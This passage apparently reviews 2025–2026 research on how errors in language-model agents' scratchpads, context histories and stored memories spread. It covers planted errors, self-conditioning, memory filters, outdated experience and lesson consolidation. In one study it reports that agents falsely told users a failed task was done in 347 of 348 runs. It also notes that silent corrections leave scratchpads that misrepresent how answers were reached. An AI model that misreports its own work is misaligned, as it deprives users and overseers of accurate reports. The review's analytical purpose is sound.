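Thinking models sometimes reach the wrong answer in their scratchpad and then give the right one. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, produced many such cases by starting the scratchpad with a faulty calculation. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The planted text claimed that 3 + 4 = 6, and the model concluded in its scratchpad that she earns $20 a day. In its reply to the user, the model redid the sum with 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct answer, $18.

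On school mathematics problems, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning silently corrected the error in 55% to 77% of cases and corrected it openly in the scratchpad in less than 6%. Anyone who read only those scratchpads would conclude that the error had carried through to the answer. Qwen3-4B corrected the error openly in 43% of cases and silently in 20%.

This looks like the opposite of Garcia's result, in which models gave the wrong answer after correct reasoning. Much of the difference is probably due to how much working the models could write before answering. Phan and colleagues' models wrote a full solution after the scratchpad closed, so they could redo the addition. Garcia's small model seems to have answered with little or no working, since it solved 6% of the problems from the question alone but 56% when it wrote its own reasoning. In a separate test with thinking switched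 on, Qwen3-8B kept a perfect score on 100 problems after Garcia corrupted the last third of each solution.

Phan and colleagues argue that the silent corrections reveal a hidden ability to detect errors. They considered two simpler explanations. One is that the models had memorised the answers from published test sets, but the R1-type models still recovered in 69% to 72% of cases on newly written problems. The other is that the models ignored the scratchpad and solved the problem again, but when the researchers hid the question, recovery fell only to between 41% and 67%.

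That shows the model does not completely ignore its scratchpad, but it may still be calculating the answer afresh, because the scratchpad repeats the facts of the problem. With the question hidden, the example still included the facts that the woman eats three eggs and uses four for muffins, which is all the model needs to get seven. The recovery rate was highest, at 67% to 80%, when the researchers closed the scratchpad right after the error, before the model could build on it.

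### The critique vector

To look for the mechanism, Phan and colleagues compared the models' internal activity in two kinds of run that both ended in a right answer. In one the scratchpad was clean, and in the other it contained the planted error. For each layer, they averaged the difference over the N training questions:

v = (1/N) × Σ (h_corrupted − h_clean)

Here h is the layer's activity, averaged over the tokens of the reply. They call v the critique vector. They translated it into words with the logit lens, which Halawi and colleagues used on intermediate layers. The top results included "Wait" and "however" in one model and "wrongly" and "Nope" in another.

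A vector made this way might only indicate that the scratchpad was corrupted. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, all of which contained a planted error. Given one run of each kind, it could identify the recovered one between 89% and 99% of the time on school mathematics. This still does not show that an error signal came before the correction, because the activity comes from the reply itself and the classifier may be responding to a correction that the model is already writing.

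Changing the model's activations gives better evidence. Adding the vector while Qwen3-4B worked on problems with planted errors raised its accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%, so the vector influences recovery, whatever it represents. Adding the vector also raised the models' scores by about 2 points on one benchmark for finding mistakes in other people's solutions. On two mathematics tests without planted errors, its effect ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5.

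### Planted errors and natural ones

Models recover much less often from mistakes they make unprompted than from planted ones. Phan and colleagues report that a wrong scratchpad led to a right answer in at most 1.9% of ordinary school mathematics problems, but most of the problems had no error to correct. Among problems where the scratchpad was wrong, the four models recovered in about 5% to 11% of cases, compared with 55% to 77% for planted errors. Tsui found similarly low rates when he showed models their own natural mistakes.

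Natural errors are generally harder for a model to correct than planted ones. A planted error such as 3 + 4 = 6 is a slip in a problem that the model can usually solve, but natural errors tend to occur where the model lacks the knowledge or skill to do better, so a second attempt is likely to fail too.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) studied natural errors and found that models' internal activity contained a signal of them, but that this signal was of little use for fixing them. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, a simple classifier trained on this activity would identify the incorrect one 95% of the time in the paper's best-studied model, and between 72% and 96% of the time across five models. The models' stated confidence barely differed, averaging 4.87 out of five for correct solutions and 4.55 for incorrect ones.

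Some of this signal may reflect the problem's difficulty rather than a particular mistake, since it was already present after the first step of reasoning. The difference between right and wrong solutions persisted when Yuan and colleagues compared solutions to the same problem, but it was small in one of the four models.

None of the attempts to use the signal helped much. Shifting the model's activity away from the error direction gained at most 4 points, and replacing it with activity from a correct solution made the output worse or incoherent. Asking the model to try again only when its answer was known to be wrong gained 1 point. These results are consistent with those of Phan and colleagues, whose vector also did little on ordinary problems.

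*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) reaches a similar result from the text alone. Inserted expressions of doubt steered four open models away from wrong lines of reasoning, but the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the location of the error was known. A "check this date" note in the accounts agent's memory might therefore prompt a second look, but the agent would still need to work out that the British supplier writes the day first.

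## Experiments that vary the error rate in a long task history

Most of the experiments described so far planted one error, or the same error several times, and measured the model's next answer. On a long task, an agent can make many different errors that accumulate in its context. Self-conditioning may then raise its error rate, but so may the growing length of the context. Even at a constant error rate, the chance that the agent has made at least one error grows with every step.

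### The arithmetic of independent errors

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. From this, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the horizon H, the length of task that the agent completes without error with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% step accuracy has a horizon of 69 steps at a 50% success rate. With 99.9% step accuracy, the horizon is 693 steps. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer at the same success rate.

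The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened before it. Self-conditioning would violate this assumption. The formula also assumes that the agent never corrects itself, so a single mistake ruins the task. That assumption would not hold for an agent that notices its mistakes.

Results on realistic tasks don't settle whether the chance of error stays constant during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord looked at tasks that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, had sorted by how long they take a person. If an agent has the same chance of failing for every minute the task would take a person, its success rate halves each time the task length grows by a fixed amount. The task length it manages 80% of the time is then about a third of the length it manages half the time. Later analyses, including one by Ord,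 concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that comparing success rates across task lengths can't establish that an agent's risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose the risk is constant within each task but higher on some tasks than on others. Among short tasks, the success rate drops with length because the agent fails more tasks of both kinds. Among long tasks, the agent already fails nearly all the high-risk ones, so extra length lowers the success rate much less, and the risk appears to fall.

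Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao found no evidence of a falling risk in METR's repeated runs. For the five strongest models in METR's older dataset, these runs suggested a rising risk. In the newer dataset, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. A rising risk could also mean that long tasks are harder for agents in ways that human working time does not capture.

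### A running total with planted errors

Sinha and colleagues avoided these problems with a simple task in which every step is equally hard and none requires planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the total. If the first word is worth 5 and the second −4, the correct replies are 5 and 1.

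The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights, with thinking turned off. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would take 69 turns. The models had almost no trouble looking up numbers or adding them when each skill was tested alone. The difficulty came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

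Self-conditioning cannot explain why these unbroken runs were so short, because a model has no errors of its own in its context until it makes the first one. But it might explain why accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. For this measure, the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

To separate the effect of errors from that of length, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. If the history contains no errors, any decline in performance between the first turn and the hundredth must come from length. All histories are equally long at the hundredth turn, so any difference in performance there between histories with different error rates must come from the errors.

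With a correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the researchers raised the share of wrong replies in the history. Larger models coped better with a long history, but their size did not protect them from the errors in it. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy declined steadily as the history contained more errors.

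Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency as in-context learning. That would fit the finding that a large model followed flipped labels when smaller ones did not. The design establishes that the errors cause the decline, but not whether the model infers that it is an unreliable calculator or has more trouble continuing an inconsistent series of totals.

### What self-conditioning adds to a long task

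An invented example shows how much self-conditioning could matter. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong until its first error and 5% wrong from then on. Over 100 steps, it takes on average 63.4 steps at the lower rate and 36.6 at the higher one. The expected number of errors is

63.4 × 0.01 + 36.6 × 0.05 ≈ 2.5

If the rate had stayed at 1%, the expected number would be 1. The chance of finishing with no errors is the same in both cases, 0.99¹⁰⁰ or about 37%, because the higher rate applies only after an error. The extra errors all fall in the other 63% of runs, where the average rises from 1.6 errors to 3.9.

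Self-conditioning therefore makes no difference to a task that a single error ruins. It matters when the agent or a person can repair a few mistakes, because it creates more of them to find. If the accounts agent misreads one date in a batch of 100 invoices, someone who spots the resulting payment error still has to look for other mistakes in the batch.

In this example, the average error rate across all runs rises from 1% at the first step to 3.5% at the hundredth, even though context length has no effect on it. A growing context could produce the same rise, so the experiment needed artificial histories to tell the two apart.

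Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, WebShop is a simulated online shop, and GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. They went through failed trajectories that another team had annotated and picked out those in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. By their estimate, 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning.

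These figures are much weaker evidence than the running totals. An agent may repeat the same useless search of the shop ten times because the first attempt is in its context, or because it knows no better way and would do the same with an empty context. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether a step in these tasks is correct is a matter of judgement.

### Thinking, self-checks and shorter histories

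Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. With thinking turned on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same at every error rate, even when all earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving the task, which may weaken its tendency to produce the most likely continuation of the text. The second is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model started its reasoning over at each turn. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

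Gemma3 models, which had not been trained to think at length, still self-conditioned when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step. For this test, the researchers had to generate flawed working to match the wrong totals in the history. If the history contained no working, the models stopped writing any, and correct working would have contradicted the wrong totals.

Deleting old reasoning is not a reliable protection either. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the thinking model gpt-oss-120b compute an MD5 hash, which converts a text into 32 characters by a fixed procedure, through 196 interdependent tool calls. A constant accuracy of 99% per call would give the right hash 14% of the time. With its earlier reasoning kept in the context, the model got it right in 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash. Another 71 runs produced none, though some of these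 were development runs that the researchers had stopped.

When Pai and Xian removed the earlier reasoning, the model's success rate collapsed. Moving the same words into the visible part of the reply didn't help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. It seems to have needed its earlier reasoning to appear in the same place as in training. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it less likely that deleting old reasoning is what generally protects thinking models.

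Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total and recalculate it if necessary before each new step. Gemma3 models that wrote out their working did better in the early turns. But the checks used extra tokens, so the models filled their context windows sooner, and then accuracy fell more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.

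The researchers kept only the most recent turns in Gemma3-12B's context, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model sustained the task. Keeping fewer turns both removed old errors and shortened the context, so the result does not show which of the two helped. The result also relies on the model needing only the last total and the next word to continue the task. An accounts agent, by contrast, may need a document that it opened many steps ago.

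### Which part of the task fails

A single score per turn can hide that some parts of a task are much more fragile than others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, processed a ledger of 400 records, each with a short code and two numbers. For each record it had to write the number of records so far, repeat the code and add the two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's own replies stayed in its context, including any mistakes. Serval ran 20 ledgers and repeated them on a second machine.

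The counter never failed in 8,000 steps, and errors in copying and adding stayed roughly level, at about 0.4% to 0.5% of steps. Errors in recognising duplicates became more frequent. In runs that had not yet had one, the chance of one rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Most of this rise came from harder cases that could only occur late in the ledger. The model missed no more of the duplicates 5 or 40 records apart than it had before. But it missed 20 of the 80 that were 150 records apart, and it wrongly called 39 new codes duplicates in the second half, compared with one in the first. The rise also remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history, though this left only five late errors on each machine. A model can therefore get worse over a long task without any self-conditioning.

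The previously reliable counter failed in all 20 runs when Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and on one machine 63% of its values were wrong. The same text had no clear effect on copying and adding. A list of the codes already seen somewhat reduced errors with duplicates but also made the counter fail in every run. Software that adds retrieved notes to an agent's context could likewise help with one part of the agent's work and disrupt another.

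In a further test, Serval raised one of the counter values in the model's own replies by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistake. It added one each time, so its later turns would all be correct by Sinha and colleagues' scoring. The accounts agent carries an error forward this way when it copies "6 May" into its cash-flow forecast, but it self-conditions if that error makes it more likely to misread the next invoice.

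An exact reminder of the correct count, repeated before every record, corrected the model within two steps. It also prevented counter errors in all 20 runs when Serval inserted the irrelevant text, while 19 runs had errors with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those later became wrong again. The reminders came from software that always knew the correct count, and an agent's software often would not know it.

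### When the error has consequences outside the context

Replacing old mistakes with correct answers helped in the running-total task, where nothing existed outside the conversation. The accounts agent's mistake, however, also scheduled a payment in the bank's system. Changing the agent's record to "payment scheduled for 5 June" would remove the bad example, but the payment would still be set for 6 May.

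*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on 319 half-finished planning tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over the tasks. The version of the history they received varied, while the plan stayed the same. The score was the share of the next two or three unfinished entries that were right at the end.

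| History given to the model | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error visible | 50.1% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |
| Original, with a note that contains no information | 50.6% |
| Original, with a note that identifies the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |

The rewritten history harmed performance even though it contained the correct value, probably in part because it marked the entry as finished and so gave the models no reason to return to it. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of the loss was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for that. Three-quarters of the gain from the truthful note was on the entry it named. The two edits differed in source as well as truth, since the note came from the user and the rewritten action appeared to be the agent's own.

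A second experiment tested the same histories with a database entry either present or missing, and found that a history without reported errors helped the agent only when it was accurate. When the entry was missing, the agent's success rate was 28% if a message said it had written the entry successfully, and 45% if the message reported a failure. When the entry was present, the rates were 49% with the success message and 38% with the failure message.

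### Why some thinking models still copy errors

Nam and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning. They let Gemini 2.5 Pro think for up to 2,048 tokens, yet planted wrong answers still lowered its accuracy sharply. Sinha and colleagues allowed their thinking models 32,000 tokens. A short limit might leave a model too few tokens to solve a hard spatial problem itself, so it relies on the answer in its context.

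The limit is unlikely to be the main reason, because thinking models have failed in the same way on problems they usually solved with a clean context. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 thinking models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one and asked for a new solution. Two of the models were from the Qwen3 family, in which Sinha and colleagues had found no self-conditioning. The table shows accuracy on 653 puzzles in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24.

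| Model | No wrong solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76.3% | 32.9% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.5% | 43.4% | 25.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.3% | 56.9% | 57.1% |

The strongest models lost much less accuracy. On 13 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% with one wrong solution in context and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%, while Qwen3-32B fell from 54.8% to 31.3%. With so few problems, the small drops are weak evidence of a real decline.

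Telling the open models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most of the tests. In the number puzzles, their new attempts still resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts from a clean context did, so the models were reusing parts of the method as well as copying the final answer. When GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own solutions, its accuracy declined from round to round.

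The most important difference from the running-total task is probably that, in Nam and colleagues' and Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the context contained a wrong answer to the same question the model had to solve, so the model could reuse it. In the running-total task, every turn asked for a new total, and an old one was no longer a possible answer. The dictionary and all the earlier words were also still in the context, so a thinking model could work out the total by a simple procedure without relying on its previous replies. A hard puzzle has no such procedure, and a wrong solution suggests a starting point.

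The errors also differed in form. Sinha and colleagues' histories contained only numbers, which a model could easily ignore. Cheng and colleagues supplied whole solutions and told the models to examine them, so the flawed reasoning was bound to enter the models' thinking.

To find out which difference matters, researchers could give the model the running-total task with several thinking limits, and then ask it to recalculate an earlier total instead of adding a new word. If a wrong total misled the model only when it was recalculating, the repeated question would be the cause. If a wrong total misled it only under a short limit, the cause would be the amount of thinking.

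Real agents face both situations. When the accounts agent moves on to another supplier's invoice, its old answer doesn't help, as in the running-total task. But if the manager asks it to confirm the date of the first payment, the wrong answer to that exact question is already in its context, and thinking offers less protection.

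## Simulations of agents that reuse stored attempts

A mistake in a stored attempt can spread to later tasks. To study this error propagation, researchers run an agent through a long series of tasks, vary the rule for which attempts enter its memory, and compare how often it succeeds under each rule.

### Three agents and four storage rules

Xiong and colleagues ran such simulations with the three agents described earlier, mostly using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The medical agent wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about hospital records. The driving agent predicted a car's path over the next three seconds in 2,000 traffic scenes. A prediction counted as a success if it was on average less than 2.5 metres from the true path. The intrusion agent gave each of 1,200 samples of network traffic measurements one of 34 labels, nearly all of them types of attack.

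Each agent started with 100 or 180 records made from training data. The researchers then compared four rules:

- **Fixed memory:** the agent keeps its starting records and adds nothing.
- **Store everything:** the agent adds every attempt.
- **Model as filter:** the agent adds an attempt only if a language model approves it.
- **True-answer check:** the agent adds an attempt only if it matches the known answer. This stands in for a careful human reviewer.

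The table shows the success rate over the whole series, with the final number of records in brackets.

| Storage rule | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | 16.9% (100) | 40.5% (180) | 60.3% (100) |
| Store everything | 13.0% (2,411) | 32.5% (2,125) | 60.0% (1,300) |
| Model as filter | 31.4% (1,881) | 37.0% (1,161) | 60.7% (1,083) |
| True-answer check | 38.9% (1,012) | 50.9% (1,178) | 63.3% (860) |

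Storing everything did worse than adding nothing for the medical and driving agents. In intrusion detection, the two rules differed by three samples out of 1,200. The true-answer check worked best for all three agents. Its success rate kept rising as the series went on, while the rate for storing everything stayed flat or fell. The table has one figure per setting and no margins of error, so the small differences in intrusion detection may be due to chance.

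The medical agent's filter was crude, relying only on the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. The agent stored about 1,780 attempts, but its accuracy of 31.4% means that only about 750 of its answers were right, so at least 1,030 of the stored attempts were wrong. Accuracy was still more than double what it was when the agent stored every attempt. Perhaps the filter kept out unfinished attempts, such as programs that kept crashing, and those were the most harmful examples to imitate. Xiong and colleagues did not test this.

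The driving agent's filter was less strict than the final score. It used a model to check whether the path generally led towards the goal, stayed on the road and avoided collisions. A path could meet all three conditions and still be more than 2.5 metres from the true one, which may be why this filter did worse than the fixed memory.

### Experience-following and error propagation

Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to what they call experience-following. When a new task closely resembles a retrieved one, the agent's output tends to resemble the retrieved output. They scored both kinds of resemblance throughout each series, using a plagiarism detector to compare the medical agent's programs. As the memory grew and the agent found closer matches, its outputs became more like the stored ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern on the driving task.

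This correlation doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Two cars approaching the same kind of junction should follow similar paths even if neither driver has seen the other. Much better evidence of imitation comes from the earlier comparison, in which the driving agent retrieved the same records but with the true paths in place of its own.

Under every storage rule, the agent initially did better with the true paths than with its own stored attempts. This gap widened over the series when the agent stored everything or used a model as a filter. With the true-answer check, the gap closed, and after about 2,000 scenes the agent did better with its own successful attempts than with the true paths.

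The gap shows that errors in stored outputs cause errors in new ones. An agent that stores everything also saves the new errors, which can then cause more. The reason the gap widened is less clear. Later records may have contained copies of earlier errors, but the agent also found closer matches as its memory grew, and it follows close matches more faithfully. The gap could therefore have widened even if the stored errors got no worse. Researchers would have to trace each error back through the records the agent had retrieved to separate the two explanations.

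### A simple model of the feedback

An invented example shows how far such a loop can go. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong when all its records are good and 70% wrong when all of them are bad, with a straight line in between:

e = 0.10 + 0.60 × b

Here e is the error rate and b the share of bad records in memory. If the agent stores everything, b eventually equals e, which gives

e = 0.10 + 0.60 × e, so e = 0.10 / 0.40 = 25%

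If each round of attempts replaces the previous one in memory, the error rate rises from 10% to 16%, 19.6% and 21.8%, and levels off at 25%. It levels off because each mistake leads to an average of 0.6 copies, which lead to 0.36 more, and so on, for a total of 2.5 mistakes including the original.

Now add a filter that stops 80% of bad records and lets all the good ones through. The share of bad records becomes

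b = 0.2e / (0.2e + 1 − e)

Substituting this into the first equation gives an error rate of about 11.5%, with 2.5% of the records bad. A filter that stopped only half the bad records would lower the error rate to 14.8%.

The model assumes that all tasks are equally hard, that the agent retrieves records at random, and that its starting records eventually make up a negligible share of its memory. It also assumes that the filter is equally likely to catch every error, which is the least realistic assumption. If the filter instead always catches four-fifths of the agent's original mistakes and never catches the other fifth or their copies, the error rate settles at 13.8%, because the only errors that get copied are ones the filter never catches. The accounts agent's misread dates would be among these errors if the filter were a model that also reads the month first.

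The model leaves out the benefit of having more good examples. In it, a perfect filter only keeps the error rate at 10%, the same as with a clean starting memory. But storing correct attempts more than doubled the accuracy of Xiong and colleagues' medical agent compared with the fixed memory.

### Deleting records by past usefulness

A filter on entry judges each attempt once, before the agent has reused it. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting records that had proved unhelpful. Under this rule, the agent deletes a record once it has retrieved it for at least five tasks if

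(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n ≤ β

Here n is the number of tasks for which the agent retrieved the record, each s is the score on one of those tasks, and β is a threshold. The same judge, either the true-answer check or the model, assigned these scores and decided which attempts entered memory.

| Judge | Deletion | Medical records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-answer check | None | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
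| True-answer check | By usefulness | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |
| Model | None | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Model | By usefulness | 32.0% | 34.0% | 53.1% |

Deletion helped all three agents when the judge had the correct answers. When the model was the judge, deletion made little difference to the medical agent and harmed the other two. Xiong and colleagues point out that a weak judge sometimes deletes good records.

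In intrusion detection, the record counts also suggest that deletion kept the records that led to answers the judge model approved, even wrong ones, and that the agent then produced more such answers. Without deletion, the judge approved 983 answers, of which at most 728 were right. With deletion, the agent gave only about 637 right answers, but the judge must have approved at least 1,015, because the memory ended up with 1,115 records.

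When the judge was reliable, many of the deleted records had closely matched new tasks, but the agent's outputs on those tasks had been quite different from the records. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. It can happen even when the record contains no mistake. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) describes how a successful attempt can include actions or assumptions about the surroundings that don't fit the new task.

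In the July 2026 version of their paper, Xiong and colleagues emphasise that later task results provide free labels for the quality of stored records. The labels are free only if the agent's software receives those results anyway. A driving agent can compare its prediction with the path the car took, but an accounts agent may not find out that it paid on the wrong date until a supplier complains.

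Many of the agents' stored records were also redundant. With the true-answer check, deleting rarely retrieved records cut the medical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy.

### Tests with newer models

Xiong and colleagues repeated part of the driving simulation with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same trends. But these runs compared the fixed memory only with versions that used the true-answer check, so they don't show whether storing everything also harms stronger models.

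*Evo-Memory* (2025) gives evidence on this from two later models. Its tests include ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. The table shows success rates for an agent that retrieves similar past attempts, first in the main test and then with failed attempts also in memory.

| Model | Task | Main test | With failed attempts also stored |
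|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Household chores | 74% | 76% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Science experiments | 46% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Household chores | 59% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Science experiments | 53% | 51% |

Each model did much worse on one of the two tasks and about the same on the other, but the affected task differed between models. The harm therefore depends on the combination of model and task, so a test on one task is weak evidence of the harm on another.

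Results from October 2026 look more favourable to storing every attempt. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested three newer open models on household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Over ten rounds, the agents stored their attempts with the outcomes, then tried new tasks with up to five retrieved attempts in context. They did better than agents with no memory in all nine combinations of model and task, with an average success rate of 53.5% versus 40.6%.

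This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two studies made different comparisons. Xiong and colleagues compared storing everything with a small memory of good examples, whereas Wang, Panaganti and Zhou compared it with no memory. A memory that contains errors can be better than none but worse than a clean one. *After the Fix* (2026) therefore recommends comparing any revised memory with both the old memory and a fresh start. An average gain can still hide tasks that the agent fails with memory but would have solved without it, so *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), which tests memory linked to its evidence, counts gains and regressions separately.

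Recording the outcomes may also have helped, since it lets a model treat a failed attempt as a warning. Older evidence suggests that models find this difficult. In *StreamBench* (2024), models that stored only their incorrect outputs got worse, sometimes scoring lower than they did with no memory, even when the prompt labeled those outputs as incorrect. Storing only correct outputs consistently helped. *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) stores only successes because a failed attempt usually contains some good steps, and the agent would first have to work out which steps caused the failure.

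### Correct records that go out of date

Even a perfect filter on entry cannot keep out a record that is correct when stored but becomes wrong later. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot* with six recent models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3. Each agent first completed a task with a calendar, task list or mail program, and the researchers kept only successful attempts. They then changed one detail of the program without announcing it and gave the agent a similar task.

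In one case, the name of the calendar's field for participants changed from "attendees" to "guests". The calendar still accepted requests that used the old name but ignored the field, so it stored an event with no participants. In another, the number for the highest priority on a task list changed from 1 to 4.

The agents could search the program's current documentation at any time. When the documentation didn't explain what a number meant, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of runs, those with experience of the current version in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. When the documentation was complete, agents without experience succeeded in 88% to 100% of runs, depending on the type of change, but those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26% to 49%. The 49% came from runs in which the tool's definition, already in the agent's context, included the new field name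 or format.

Experience made the agents much less likely to check the documentation. When the field names appeared only in the documentation, agents without experience always searched it before acting. When a number had changed its meaning, they searched it in 70% of runs. Agents with experience searched it in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was still valid. In the main tests, the earlier task was part of the same conversation, but the failure also occurred with memory files, retrieved notes and saved skills. It became more common as the number of earlier tasks grew.

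With complete documentation, 348 runs failed, and in 347 of them the agents told the user that the task was done. A filter like the medical agent's, which relied on the agent's own signal that it had finished, would probably have stored nearly all of these failures as good examples. Deleting records by usefulness score could eventually remove the outdated ones, but only if the scores came from checking what the program had actually stored.

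When Xu and colleagues wrote the earlier task by hand and included a step that checked the documentation or the result, the agents also copied the check along with the old request, and most of the harm disappeared. Experiments with handwritten histories that include such checks can therefore underestimate how much an agent's real history would mislead it.

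## Simulations of agents that rewrite experience into lessons

The agents in the previous section stored their attempts much as they happened, so a bad record usually came from a bad attempt. An agent that consolidates its attempts into lessons can also introduce errors while rewriting them. Suppose the accounts agent has read every date correctly and noted that its British supplier writes the day first. If a later update shortens this note to "The day comes first on invoices," the agent will misread the dates on American invoices.

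### One pass and repeated updates

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Dylan Zhang, Yanshan Lin and colleagues tested whether consolidation itself creates errors by giving models correct material to consolidate. They used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the model has to write a program that makes the same change to a new grid. The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions. GPT-5.4 then tried the same puzzles again with the lessons in its context.

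When GPT-5.4 consolidated all the solutions in one pass, it solved 18 of the 19 puzzles. When it received them one at a time and updated its lessons after each, its score fell to 10 of 19 by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, which suggests that the repeated rewriting caused the drop.

The paper gives the failure rate as 54% in its abstract and 46% in its introduction. Nine failures out of 19 is 47%, so the abstract appears to have reported the success rate as the failure rate.

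The starting score of 100% is also too high, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, some perhaps by luck. In ten repeats of the experiment, consolidating in one batch averaged 70.0% and streaming the solutions averaged 55.8%. The gap between the two methods shrank from 42 points to 14, which is still well beyond the variation between runs.

A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved in at least half of its runs without memory. The table shows the results of ten runs.

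| Memory | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| Lessons after one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| Lessons after ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The selection also favours the first row here, but it can't explain the drop of nearly 17 points between the first and tenth rounds, since both scores came from runs with memory. It can't easily explain the last column either. A model with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle has about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row, yet after one round of updates there were 11 puzzles that GPT-5.4 never solved.

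The average hardly moved in that first round because the model became more reliable on the other 22 puzzles, solving them about 83% of the time. The lessons seem to have made the model stick to approaches that worked for some puzzles and failed on others. In Nam and colleagues' study, planted answers similarly made a model's answers more uniform, whether or not they were right.

### Longer runs and stronger agents

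The same researchers found that lessons often help at first. In the simulated science experiments, scores peaked after about 20 updates and then declined, in some cases falling below the score without memory. In the simulated online shop, an agent succeeded in 64% of tasks with lessons from 8 examples but only 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory.

They also let four recent models manage their own memory through a programming agent, with full freedom to inspect, revise and delete entries. The table shows the share of 50 puzzles that each model solved.

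| Model | No memory | Best score during the run | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

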